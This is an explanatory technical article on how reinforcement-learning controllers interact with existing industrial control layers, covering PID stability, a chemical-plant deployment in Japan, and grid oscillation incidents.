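# How learned controllers fail when placed on top of existing industrial control systems

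## How industrial plants are controlled and where learned controllers are attached

An industrial control system is the set of instruments, computers and valves that keeps a chemical plant, power station or factory at the conditions its operators have chosen. Most of these systems run fixed logic: feedback loops, start-up sequences and shutdown rules that engineers wrote for the plant's original design, often decades ago, and have patched ever since. A learned controller chooses actions using a rule learned from data or a simulation rather than one written by an engineer. Companies now install learned controllers above the existing fixed loops, sequences and interlocks (the legacy control logic), which keep running underneath. Many failures arise at the interface between the two, so it matters what each part reads and writes, and how quickly it acts.

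A distillation column contains nearly all the parts of an industrial control system. It is a tall steel vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Feed enters partway up, and a heat exchanger at the bottom, called the reboiler, boils the liquid with steam or with waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. Vapour rises through a stack of trays. The substance with the lower boiling point leaves at the top, and the other leaves at the bottom. Operators watch the purity of the products, the pressure, the level of liquid in the base and the steam bill. These conflict, because more heat usually improves purity but also raises the steam bill and lowers the liquid level.

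### The layers of control

Sensors on the column measure temperature, pressure, flow and level. Control valves receive a number, usually between 0 and 100 percent open, and an actuator moves the valve to that position. Between sensor and valve there is usually a PID controller, the standard feedback controller, which acts on the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The error is the setpoint (the target value) minus the measurement. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, give the form that a computer evaluates at each time step:

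$$u_t = K_p e_t + \frac{K_p}{\tau_i}\sum_{k=0}^{t} e_k + K_p \tau_d\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

Here $u_t$ is the command, $e_t$ the error, $K_p$ the proportional gain, and $\tau_i$ and $\tau_d$ the integral and derivative times, counted in steps. For example, suppose a controller holds one tray at 80 °C by adjusting the steam valve. Its gain $K_p$ is 3 percent of valve travel per degree, $\tau_i = 10$, $\tau_d = 2$, and $u_t$ is measured from the valve's usual opening. The tray is at 78 °C, so the error is 2. One step earlier it was 1.5, and the errors so far add up to 5. The proportional term contributes 6 points of valve travel, the integral term 1.5 and the derivative term 3, so the valve opens 10.5 points beyond its usual position.

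The integral term brings the column all the way back to its target. If the feed becomes permanently colder, the column needs a lasting increase in steam, but a purely proportional controller supplies extra steam only while some error remains. The accumulated sum keeps changing until the error is zero, then holds the valve where it is. (This accumulation does harm once the valve is fully open and can open no further, a condition called windup.) Choosing $K_p$, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_d$ is called tuning. Stronger settings correct errors faster, but if they are too strong, the corrections overshoot and the column starts to swing. Good values also change with the operating point, so PID controllers on nonlinear processes often need re-tuning or a schedule of different gains for different conditions, as Bloor and colleagues note.

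The temperature controller can move the steam valve indirectly through cascade control, in which an outer controller sets a target and an inner controller moves the equipment to reach it. On the column, the temperature controller writes a setpoint for steam flow, and a flow controller opens or closes the valve until the flow matches. If the pressure in the steam main drops, the flow controller restores the flow within seconds, long before the tray cools.

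The arrangement depends on the inner loop being much faster than the outer loop. Engineers describe speed by a time constant, which *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) defines as the time a component takes to complete 63.2 percent of its response to a sudden change. For a simple first-order response with time constant $\tau$, the share completed after time $t$ is $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$. After 30 seconds, a steam loop with a time constant of 5 seconds has completed 99.8 percent of a requested change, while one with a time constant of 60 seconds has completed 39 percent. An outer controller that acts every 30 seconds can treat the five-second loop as if it delivered steam on request, but the sixty-second loop is still responding to one request when the next arrives.

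A distributed control system (DCS) is the computer system that runs a plant's loops, alarms and operator screens. Each loop has a mode, which determines who or what commands the equipment and by which rule. In manual mode, an operator types in a valve opening. In automatic mode, the PID controller holds a setpoint typed in by the operator. In remote setpoint mode, another controller supplies the setpoint. Well-designed switching logic matches the old and new commands before a mode change so that the valve does not jump, which engineers call bumpless transfer.

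Many plants run model predictive control above the PID loops. A mathematical model of the column forecasts how temperatures and levels will respond to several possible sequences of moves. The software picks the best sequence, applies its first move and soon repeats the calculation. Bloor and colleagues describe the usual hierarchy, in which a real-time optimiser chooses the most economical operating point and the predictive controller works towards it by sending setpoints to the PID controllers. Suppliers often sell the predictive layer as advanced process control (APC).

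An interlock is fixed protective logic that forces or forbids an action when a stated condition holds. For instance, it may block steam to the reboiler while the bottom pump is off. Many interlocks run inside the DCS. A safety instrumented system, by contrast, has its own sensors, logic and valves, and is used only to bring the plant to a safe state. If the column's pressure passes a set value, the system shuts off the steam regardless of the DCS's commands, an automatic shutdown called a trip. Engineers keep this system separate from the DCS so that one failed sensor or software fault cannot disable both control and protection.

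The time scales below are rough orders of magnitude for a large column, and individual plants differ widely.

| Layer | Example on the column | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instrumented system | Shuts off steam on very high pressure | A second or less to decide, seconds for the valve to close |
| Interlocks in the DCS | Block steam while the bottom pump is off | About a second |
| Inner PID loop | Holds steam flow | New command every 0.1 to 1 second, settles in seconds |
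| Outer PID loop | Holds tray temperature or base level | Minutes |
| Model predictive control | Moves several setpoints together | New calculation about every minute, effects over an hour or more |
| Real-time optimisation | Chooses the cheapest operating point | Hours to a day |

### Policies and reinforcement learning

A learned controller's policy is the trained function that turns measurements into commands, $u_t = \pi(x_t)$, where $x_t$ lists the current measurements and $u_t$ the commands. A PID controller also turns measurements into commands, but it has only three tuning numbers, which an engineer can easily keep track of. A modest neural network that takes input from a hundred sensors has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, none of which means anything by itself.

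Reinforcement learning sets those numbers by trial and error. At each step the policy acts, the process moves to a new state, and a formula that an engineer has written assigns a score, the reward $r_t$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. One common family of methods runs the current policy many times, estimates how $J$ would change with each parameter $\theta$, and takes a small step uphill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J$, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the step. For the column, the reward might deduct points for every percent by which the level strays from target and for every tonne of steam. Since early trials include very bad actions, developers normally train on a simulator,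 and Bloor and colleagues caution that the quality of the result then depends heavily on how faithful the simulator is.

Writing a suitable reward is difficult. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated machine that must reach a target output while limiting energy use and wear. The benchmark's original reward included only energy and wear, so it encouraged inaction. A reward based only on squared error did not penalize control effort, so it encouraged policies that swing abruptly between extremes. The team settled on a weighted sum, with the error divided by ten and then squared, and energy and wear each multiplied by 0.005.

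Even with that reward, training was unreliable. The group, which works for a company that sells AI for factory automation, trained each of three algorithms 50 times from different random starting points. Two of the algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, either solved the task or failed outright, with little in between. One failed TD3 policy drove the output to 100 when the target was 70. Good and bad runs used the same algorithm, simulator and reward, so approving one trained policy gives little assurance about the next one trained the same way.

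Control engineers expect closed-loop stability and the removal of lasting error. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that standard reinforcement learning formulations do not inherently address either. In a stable PID loop, the integral term removes lasting error by design, but a policy that reads only the present measurements has no such term unless its designers add one.

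### Four places to attach a learned controller

In their review of heating and ventilation in buildings, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues classify uses of reinforcement learning by where the policy joins the control loop. They observe that the physical loop stays the same wherever the policy joins it, but that each position needs its own justification. With small changes, their classification also applies to a distillation column.

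The most conservative option is to let the policy tune a PID controller. The policy reads the recent errors and operating conditions and sets $K_p$, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_d$, while the PID formula still computes every valve movement. Bloor and colleagues (2024) built the formula into the last layer of a policy and tested it on a simulated stirred reactor. This policy followed setpoints better than both a PID controller with fixed gains and a policy without the PID layer, particularly on setpoint paths outside the training range.

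A policy that keeps the formula and changes only its gains can still make a column oscillate, unless engineers restrict the range of gains it can set. Changing a gain can also move the valve suddenly. Suppose the errors in the earlier example have accumulated to 100 and the tray is exactly on target. The integral term then holds the valve 30 points open. If the policy raises $K_p$ from 3 to 4, the integral term rises to 40 and the valve opens another 10 points, even though there is no error to correct. Many commercial controllers store the integral contribution in a way that avoids this, but engineers have to check that theirs does.

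A policy can instead choose setpoints. It reads measurements from across the unit, and perhaps energy prices, and writes targets for PID loops or a predictive controller. The regulatory loops stay beneath it and keep handling fast disturbances. In their survey, Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which a policy sets the economic schedule and a predictive controller below it enforces the constraints. Bougie, Onishi and Tsuruoka also left existing controllers in place in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Controller Guidance with Integrated Self-Supervision for Process Control*. On a simulated vinyl acetate plant with 109 sensors, their policy acted on two to five PID controllers once a minute, within a fixed band around their initial values, and recovered from feed disturbances better than those controllers did alone.

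Learning can also finish before the plant runs. Gu and colleagues froze two machine settings that their best policy had found and used a re-tuned PID controller for the part of the job that changes during operation. This combination scored −203.46, against −204.92 for the best learned policy and −291.56 for a PID controller with the settings left at neutral. Both frozen settings were at the limits of their permitted ranges, so simply trying combinations of the extreme values might have found them too. The running loop no longer contained a learned policy, so the all-or-nothing training results did not affect operation.

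A policy may also add a correction to an existing controller's output, so that the valve receives $u_t + \Delta u_t$. The policy reads the measurements and usually the PID command, and writes only the increment, which designers can cap at a few percent of valve travel. The PID controller still acts at full strength beneath it, so if the loop has integral action and a fixed setpoint, a constant correction has no lasting effect. Suppose the policy adds a constant 5 points of steam to keep the column from running cold. The tray warms, the error turns negative, and the integral term shrinks until it has removed the 5 points. The correction can improve the column's response to a disturbance, but it cannot move the column to a better operating point.

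Finally, a policy can read the measurements and set valve openings directly, with no feedback loop beneath it on those valves. Operating limits, interlocks and the safety instrumented system remain in place. If steam pressure drops, no inner flow loop compensates, so the column receives less heat until the policy's next action. However, the policy can coordinate several valves at once in ways that single loops cannot.

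### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials chose direct valve control for a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The business belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, described the project at a 2026 user conference held by Yokogawa, the control-system supplier that built the learned controller. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports the talk, and Yokogawa supported the article's production. Yokogawa's documents and two Japanese government publications provide further details.

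Most of the plant already ran automatically, but on this column operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow could upset the balance quickly. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recalled trying and failing to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control. Sakura said the company deliberately left alone the loops where conventional control worked well.

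Work began in August 2020. The two companies built a simulator of the column, and FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, learned on it by trial and error. They used a simulator because trial and error on the real plant was impractical, according to METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook on industrial safety technology from Japan's economy ministry. The engineers then checked the policy against past plant data, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and against live data. According to Yokogawa (2022), one of the tests was whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. The team went back to training when the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear.

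For the next six months people stood between the policy and the plant. Operators reviewed each recommended valve position and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes the system in this advisory form. The policy read data such as feed rate, temperature and product quantities, its developers confined its output to the equipment's allowable safe range, and interlocks and alarms ran independently of it. (The same document covers a plant-control system by ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks, which is a different project and learned from historical data.)

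The policy ran in closed loop for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, setting the two valves through the DCS. By Sakura's account, there was no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Operators adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 rounds of changes over the same period. Rule-based limits constrained the policy, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off. One member of the plant staff remembered several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run therefore stayed uninterrupted partly because of those conversations, as well as the policy's performance.

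After a maintenance shutdown, the controller went back into service, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption. Over the year, it had kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and steam use was 40 percent lower than under manual control. Staff reported that it kept the level within ±5 percent of target and that they hoped to reach ±2 percent. Sakura said that by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without model-related problems.

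A footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement defines the baseline for the 40 percent saving as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total fuel use. That baseline reflects people adjusting two valves by hand. The failed earlier attempts suggest that conventional automation was not an easy alternative, but neither company has published a side-by-side trial of conventional automation and the learned controller.

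Yokogawa's documents also give conflicting accounts of how long one policy stayed in use. The 2023 announcement says the same model remained in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. According to the later interview, a new, more stable version started work in April 2022 after the maintenance shutdown. The two passages may use "model" differently, but they do not support the claim that a single unchanged policy kept working after the plant changed.

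The deployment is still impressive because a learned controller has controlled a real column in commercial production for years, on a task the plant's existing tools could not handle. The setting was also favourable, with only two valves, a slow process, an existing manual control routine to fall back on, and a long period of human review.

### The incident record

ENEOS and Yokogawa describe a success, and companies rarely give conference talks about failures. Their documents do not establish whether any official investigation has named a learned controller as a cause of an industrial accident. There is also little experience with learned controllers operating valves directly in chemical plants. Yokogawa claimed a world first in 2022 based on its own survey, and if that claim is right, the practice is only a few years old.

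A few years of operation on one column provide little evidence about rare failures. If problems occur at a constant average rate $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. With $T = 4$, that chance falls to 5 percent when $\lambda$ is about 0.75. Four years without a model-related problem are therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an average of one every 16 months.

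Accidents with conventional controllers go back much further, and investigators have analyzed many of them in detail. They are relevant to learned controllers because several of the failure mechanisms do not depend on the source of a command. A fully open steam valve cannot pass more steam, whether the command comes from an engineer's equation or a neural network. An outer controller of either kind that acts faster than the inner loop can follow will respond to moves the inner loop has not finished. An operator can also believe a loop is in automatic when it is in manual, whatever controller is on top. For mechanisms like these, an old investigation shows that the failure is physically possible in a real plant, how it unfolded, and which safeguards held.

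We cannot use such cases to estimate a rate for learned controllers, or even to judge whether it would be higher or lower. A policy that moves two valves together might avoid a conflict that two separate PID loops would create. It might also behave strangely in conditions its simulator never produced, and a PID controller, with only three tuning numbers, has no close equivalent of this fault. The conventional record is also a skewed sample, because investigators study serious accidents but mostly not near misses. Their methods may not transfer well either. After an accident, an investigator can read a PID controller's gains and an interlock's conditions and work out what they must have done. An investigator cannot read tens of thousands of network parameters this way, and would have to rely on whatever the plant had logged of the policy's inputs, its outputs, and which version was running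 at the time.

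## Oscillation between two controllers that are each stable

A steam-flow loop can settle well after every setpoint change, and the outer controller that sends it setpoints can have worked well on another column, but the two may still oscillate indefinitely once connected. Testing each one alone would not reveal the problem, because the oscillation depends on how strongly the outer controller reacts and how long the effect of its last move takes to appear in its measurements.

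### Loop gain, lag and delay

Suppose an engineer cuts the loop at the outer controller's input and feeds in a small sine wave in place of the real error. The controller turns the wave into setpoint changes, the inner loop adjusts the steam flow to follow them, and the tray temperature rises and falls in response. The loop gain at that frequency is the amplitude of the wave returning from the sensor divided by the amplitude of the input wave. The returning wave is also delayed, and engineers express the delay as phase lag, with 360 degrees equal to one full cycle.

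Feedback normally opposes an error, so a tray that is too warm gets less steam. But a correction that is half a cycle (180 degrees) late arrives after the error has changed sign, so it adds to the error. In simple loops like this one, the oscillation shrinks with each pass around the loop and dies out if the loop gain is below 1 at the frequency where the lag reaches 180 degrees, and grows if the gain there is above 1.

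A first-order lag, such as a slow flow loop or a thermometer in a thick metal sheath, shrinks fast waves and delays them by at most a quarter of a cycle. A pure delay, such as a network link, doesn't shrink them. Its phase lag in degrees is $360fT$ for a frequency $f$ and a delay $T$, so it keeps growing as the frequency rises. Controllers that act at intervals also add some delay. One that updates once a minute and holds each command until the next acts roughly half a minute late.

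### A worked example

Let the inner loop have a lag $T_1$ and the measurement a lag $T_2$. The outer controller integrates the error with gain $k$, which means that it moves the setpoint at a rate of $k$ times the error. If one unit of setpoint eventually produces one unit of measured change, the connected system obeys

$$T_1T_2s^3+(T_1+T_2)s^2+s+k=0$$

Each solution $s$ corresponds to a motion that changes over time as $e^{st}$. The motion dies out if the real part of $s$ is negative and grows if it is positive. The Routh test gives the answer from the coefficients alone, without solving the equation. For a cubic with positive coefficients, every motion dies out exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the two outer ones. Here that means $T_1+T_2 > T_1T_2k$, or

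$$k<\frac{1}{T_1}+\frac{1}{T_2}$$

With lags of 2 minutes and 1 minute, the limit is 1.5 per minute, and an outer controller with $k=0.6$ is well below it. If wear or retuning raises the lags to 10 and 5 minutes, the limit falls to 0.3 per minute, and the outer loop becomes unstable even though its controller hasn't changed. At the frequency where the phase lag is 180 degrees, the loop gain has risen from 0.4 to 2. The inner loop is still stable and reaches every setpoint, but five times more slowly, so a technician testing it alone would call it sluggish.

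Solving the cubic shows how the swings behave, here for $k=0.6$ and for a gentler outer controller with $k=0.1$.

| Outer gain (per minute) | Lags of 2 and 1 minutes | Lags of 10 and 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13-minute swings, each a quarter the size of the last | 34-minute swings, each about twice the size of the last |
| 0.1 | Settles with no visible swing | 73-minute swings, each about a sixth the size of the last |

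The gentler controller remains stable because it is slower than everything beneath it. If the inner loop responded instantly, an integrating controller would remove 63 percent of an error in $1/k$ minutes. That is 10 minutes for $k=0.1$ but only 1.7 minutes for $k=0.6$, which is shorter than the combined lag of 3 minutes even when the equipment is new. Control engineers therefore usually want an outer loop to be several times slower than the inner one. This practice, called time-scale separation, makes errors last longer.

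If the model omits either lag, the cubic becomes a quadratic and the modeled system is stable for every positive $k$. A policy trained on a simulator without the sensor's lag could therefore be stable in simulation at a gain that makes the real column unstable.

Lags like these change in service. *Beyond Retuning* (2026), an industry conference paper, reports that control loops in pulp and paper mills gradually degrade after commissioning through mechanical wear, changed process conditions, adjusted filters and operators' interventions. A heavier filter on a measurement directly increases $T_2$. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* describes a plant where an environmental team checked valves for leaks and tightened the packing around the leaky ones. Weeks later, although the control logic had not changed, operators complained of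 sluggish response and oscillation, and the control engineer had a technician loosen the packing again.

### The local slope of a policy

A neural network has no tuning number called $k$, but near any one operating condition it behaves as if it had one. Suppose a policy outputs the rate at which the setpoint should move, $\pi(e,z)$, where $e$ is the temperature error and $z$ stands for everything else it reads, such as feed rate and outdoor temperature. For small errors,

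$$\pi(e,z)\approx\pi(0,z)+\left.\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial e}\right|_{e=0}e$$

The slope $\partial\pi/\partial e$ replaces $k$ in the Routh test and can vary with $z$. With lags of 10 and 5 minutes, a policy with a slope of 0.2 at the normal feed rate and 0.6 at a high one would pass a month of trials at normal feed, then start to oscillate when production rose. Engineers can calculate the slope by differentiating the network at recorded operating conditions. With several measurements and setpoints, the slope becomes a matrix, and a policy with internal memory adds its own lags. The test's accuracy is limited by how well the engineers know the current lags beneath the policy.

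The swing may stop growing before anything trips. Suppose the policy has a slope of 0.6 but never moves the setpoint faster than 0.6 °C per minute. Its output stops increasing for errors beyond 1 °C, so its average response per degree of error falls as the swing gets bigger. A standard approximation, which treats the swing as a sine wave, gives a steady cycle, called a limit cycle, of about 2.5 °C either side of the target, repeating every 44 minutes. This could persist for months as unexplained variation in product quality.

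Simulations support the concern about higher production. *A Plantwide Simulation Library for Control-Oriented Design* (2026) combined seven simulated plants with six kinds of upset and 48 settings of controller tuning and analyser delay, for 2,016 runs. Limit cycles appeared in 82 of them. They occurred in 50 of the 336 runs with a 20 percent increase in throughput, or about 15 percent, compared with about 2 percent of the runs with other upsets. Most of the limit cycles came from one plant design, and they became more common as it recirculated more liquid. The damping ratio, a standard linear measure of how fast small swings die out, only partly separated oscillating runs from settled ones, so local slopes are a useful check on a policy but will miss some cycles.

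### Erratic policies and action smoothing

Some policies change their commands sharply at every step, much faster than an engineer would expect given the lags in the loop. The usual cause is a reward that doesn't penalize control effort, like the squared-error reward that Gu and colleagues abandoned. A slow process averages out rapid switching, so the temperature record can look good while the valve wears out. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) describes the same trade-off in heating and ventilation, where rapid switching may bring small short-term gains but wears valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment. The reward usually omits stability as well. Partly for this reason, Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, kept a conventional controller working alongside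 their policy on a simulated chemical plant, though their reward still counted only the distance from setpoint.

Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller*, trained four policies to tune a PID controller, each with 500,000 training iterations. The simulated process was unstable, so its output diverged exponentially unless the controller held it. Three of the policies brought the output to the setpoint. The fourth, trained with an algorithm called SAC, made oscillating updates to the PID settings, and the output diverged a second time and never settled. Few plant loops are this unstable. Ma and Zhang also show only one response per algorithm, and Gu and colleagues' identical training runs differed so much that the ranking of the algorithms deserves little weight. The experiment does show that a PID formula between the policy and the process does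 not prevent erratic behaviour.

A common remedy is to charge the policy for moving. The building-control team in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency* subtracts discomfort, power use and a smoothness penalty from the reward. One version of the penalty is

$$\beta\sum_{d}|a_{t,d}-a_{t-1,d}|$$

where $a_{t,d}$ is command number $d$ at time $t$ and $\beta$ sets the price. Another version replaces each change $|\Delta a|$ with $\log(1+|\Delta a|)$, which tolerates occasional large adjustments. Under the first version, one move of 10 points costs the same as ten moves of 1 point. Under the logarithmic version the single large move costs 2.4 and the ten small ones cost 6.9, so the policy has a reason to save up its corrections and make them in jumps. This may suit a worn damper, but it would be a poor choice above a slow inner loop.

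Smoothness penalties reduce switching. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several such penalties on four standard control benchmarks. Penalising the third derivative of the action, which leaves a steady ramp unpenalised, produced the smoothest policies, and their performance remained competitive. In building control, smooth policies switched equipment 60 percent less.

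Smoothing also has drawbacks. Some methods limit how much a policy's output may change when its inputs change slightly, which caps the slope that stands in for $k$. The Routh test requires such a cap, but one that applies everywhere also weakens the policy where a strong response is safe and useful. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that such broad constraints can degrade performance as the smoothing gets stronger. Ahn, Lee and colleagues instead penalised changes between consecutive actions and raised the penalty gradually during training. This cut oscillation substantially in simulated and real-world tests without losing performance. They tested it for robots, which have far shorter lags than a distillation column.

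Averaging a policy's recent actions is simpler still, but it adds delay. Ma and Zhang tried three kinds of average. All three made the control signal smoother, but two noticeably delayed the response. The third, in which each executed action is 30 percent new and 70 percent carried over, worked best. But on a simulated pair of water tanks, this kind of smoothing alone reduced the accumulated error slightly in the first half of the test and increased it in the second half, by 23 percent in the final quarter. It worked much better when combined with a forecast of future rewards.

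The worked example shows why an engineer should not simply attach such a filter to a finished controller. Applied once a minute, the 30–70 average acts like an additional lag of about 2.8 minutes. With the healthy lags of 2 minutes and 1 minute, the limit on $k$ then drops from 1.5 to about 0.51, and the outer controller with $k=0.6$ becomes unstable. (Ma and Zhang trained with the smoothing in place, which gives a policy the chance to allow for it.)

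Smoothness penalties also do little to prevent slow oscillations. With one action per minute, a sine wave with a 34-minute period incurs about one seventeenth the penalty of a command of the same amplitude that flips between its extremes at every step, so a policy can score very well on smoothness while driving a slowly growing oscillation.

### The Eastern Interconnection oscillation of 11 January 2019

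Early on 11 January 2019, power flows began to swing across the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that covers most of the eastern United States and Canada. The incident did not involve a learned controller. In *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's high-voltage grid, traces the swings to one bad electrical connection at a Florida power station.

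The station had four gas turbines and a steam turbine that ran on their waste heat. The control system calculated the steam turbine's electrical output using a voltage signal from a potential transformer, which scales high voltage down to a level instruments can read. One of the transformer's connections, in a cabinet drawer, had been weakening, possibly because of vibration. Staff had seen odd spikes in the power reading since August 2018, but only every few weeks, and the spikes looked like a brief loss of signal.

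On 11 January the connection opened completely, and the calculated output fell well below the actual output. The turbine had a protective function called power-load imbalance control, which compares the steam going in with the electricity coming out. A large gap normally means the generator has suddenly lost its load, in which case the steam would spin the turbine dangerously fast. The gap passed the 20 percent threshold, so the function shut the intercept valves, which admit steam to the later stages of the turbine.

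With the valves shut, the real electrical output dropped quickly. As it and the steam input approached zero, the calculated gap disappeared and a timer started. When the timer ran out, the valves reopened and the turbine picked up load again. The voltage signal was still wrong, so the gap reappeared and the valves shut again. Each cycle took about four seconds, and the turbine's output swung by about 200 MW from peak to trough.

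The plant had three transducers that each sent a power reading to the DCS, which required two of the three to match. All three drew on the same potential transformer, so when it failed, their readings were wrong but still matched, and the DCS accepted them. The generator's protective relays used different transformers, measured the voltage correctly and detected nothing wrong.

The DCS raised the alarm the operators needed, for the power-load imbalance function, but they could not see it during the event. They received alarms for turbine thrust and the lost voltage signal, and then noticed the valves opening and closing. While they looked for a cause, grid staff repeatedly called the control room to ask whether anything was wrong. After about 18 minutes the plant's superintendent decided to trip the turbine, and the swings stopped.

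A 200 MW power swing at one plant affected half a continent because it repeated every four seconds, or at 0.25 Hz, which matched a natural mode of the Eastern Interconnection. A natural mode is a pattern in which the generators of one region of a large grid swing against those of another at a characteristic frequency, in this case 0.24–0.25 Hz. A repeating push at that frequency produces a larger swing than the same push at other frequencies, an effect called resonance. Power swings reached about 50 MW in New England, more than a thousand miles away. NERC calls the event a forced oscillation, which is a sustained swing driven by a repeating input rather than by the system's own instability.

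Strong resonance requires a matching frequency, a source at a sensitive location and a poorly damped mode. The first two were present, but the mode was well damped, with a damping ratio of 12.9 percent. In the simplest model of a mode, a periodic push at the natural frequency produces a swing $1/(2\zeta)$ times as large as a steady push of the same strength would, where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio. That factor is about 4 at 12.9 percent and would have been about 17 at 3 percent. In this model, the swing reaches its full size within about 20 seconds, which does not explain why the voltage swings at one 230 kV substation doubled during the event, from about 4 kV to about 8 kV, while the turbine's own swings stayed constant. NERC said that the growth was not well understood.

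Nothing operators did elsewhere on the grid reduced the swings, though some took generators off automatic control. Retuning or disconnecting healthy controllers cannot stop a forced oscillation while its source keeps running. The regional coordinators confirmed the source only hours later. Their telephone hotline was out of order, so they called one another individually, and some passed on wrong information.

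NERC advised designers to keep repeating timers in turbine controls away from the natural periods of the grid, generally about 1.25 to 10 seconds. NERC did not discuss learned controllers, but the same check makes sense for their action intervals. A policy that acts every two seconds and alternates between two commands has a period of four seconds, which is within that range. NERC also called for turbine controls without single points of failure, and suggested that the imbalance function should trip the unit if its alarm persists. A policy that reads three copies of one bad signal is no better protected than a vote among those copies, even if it was trained on a lot of data in which the three agreed.

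### Communication delay in plant-level inverter control

Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters with their own fast controls. A plant-level controller measures voltage and frequency where the site joins the grid and sends power commands over a communication network to up to hundreds of inverters. The inverter manufacturer designs the inverters' controls, but another company may design the plant-level controller. A learned controller that a vendor adds to an old industrial plant would be in much the same position as the plant-level controller.

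In *IBR Power Plant Frequency Control Design Consideration*, Fan, Miao and Ramasubramanian simulated a 100 MW site with solar panels and a battery. The plant-level controller raised power when the grid frequency fell, in proportion to a gain $k$, and its commands took 50 to 100 milliseconds to arrive. By the formula for phase lag, a 50-millisecond delay alone adds 180 degrees of lag at 10 Hz, and a 100-millisecond delay adds the same at 5 Hz.

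The team then simulated the loss of a transmission line. With $k=0.1$ and a 50-millisecond delay, the site stayed stable. Doubling the gain to 0.2 produced oscillations at about 7 Hz, close to the 8 Hz that a simplified calculation had predicted. With the longer delay, power oscillated at about 4 Hz and 12 Hz together, swinging by about 50 percent of nominal power from peak to trough. A weaker connection to the grid also raises the loop gain, because each change in power shifts the local voltage angle further. Losing a line can therefore destabilise a controller whose settings have not changed.

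A slower frequency sensor helped, even though additional lag made the column example worse. The troublesome swings were too fast for the sensor to follow, so they reached the controller much reduced. With this sensor the higher gain was stable on a strong grid, but the site still oscillated at about 4 Hz after the loss of a line. It worked better to have the plant-level controller compare the power delivered with the power it had requested, and feed the difference through a slow proportional-integral loop. This in effect made the outer layer slower than the delay beneath it, and cut the loop's response between 1 and 20 Hz by a factor of about 3 to 10, depending on the settings. When the team switched this loop on during an oscillation, the swings died away, and the gain could then rise to 0.6 before they returned.

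Similar oscillations have happened on real grids, all with conventional controllers. Fan and colleagues list 4 Hz swings at a Texas wind farm after its grid connection weakened, and 0.1 Hz swings at large Californian solar plants once their exports passed a threshold. Most of the known cases involve voltage control. For frequency control they cite one real event, a 19.5 Hz oscillation on an island in Hawaii in 2021. Several events at about 3 to 20 Hz have occurred in Great Britain since 2021, and Kawal (2026), in *Oscillation Events in the Great Britain Power System*, attributes them to interactions between controls, mistuned controllers and problems with the circuits that track grid frequency. In the summer of 2023 one installation was the main contributor, and others disconnected or reduced output unexpectedly. (Oscillations also preceded the Iberian blackout of April 2025, which involved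 much more than two interacting controllers.)

Grid operators now treat this oscillation as a design problem to settle before connection. NESO, which operates the British grid, has proposed stability studies in response to the growing number of oscillation events. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, has issued non-binding guidance on detecting forced oscillations from wind farms. The guidance accompanies connection rules that the European Commission has not yet adopted. Chemical plants and paper mills have no equivalent body to require a study before someone adds an outer controller.

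### Loops that already oscillate

A learned controller may also inherit oscillations from existing loops. Horch and Heiber, in *On Evaluating Control Performance on Large Data Sets*, examined 20 control loops in the section of a pulp mill that prepares the fibre stock. Software recorded about 20 minutes of data from every loop once a day for more than a year, for 424 sets in all. Eight of the 20 loops oscillated regularly. The true number was probably higher, because one other loop had a cycle of about an hour, too long to detect in a 20-minute recording. Three of the loops tended to oscillate at the same times. Another oscillated strongly during only part of the year, so an audit on a single day could easily have missed the problem.

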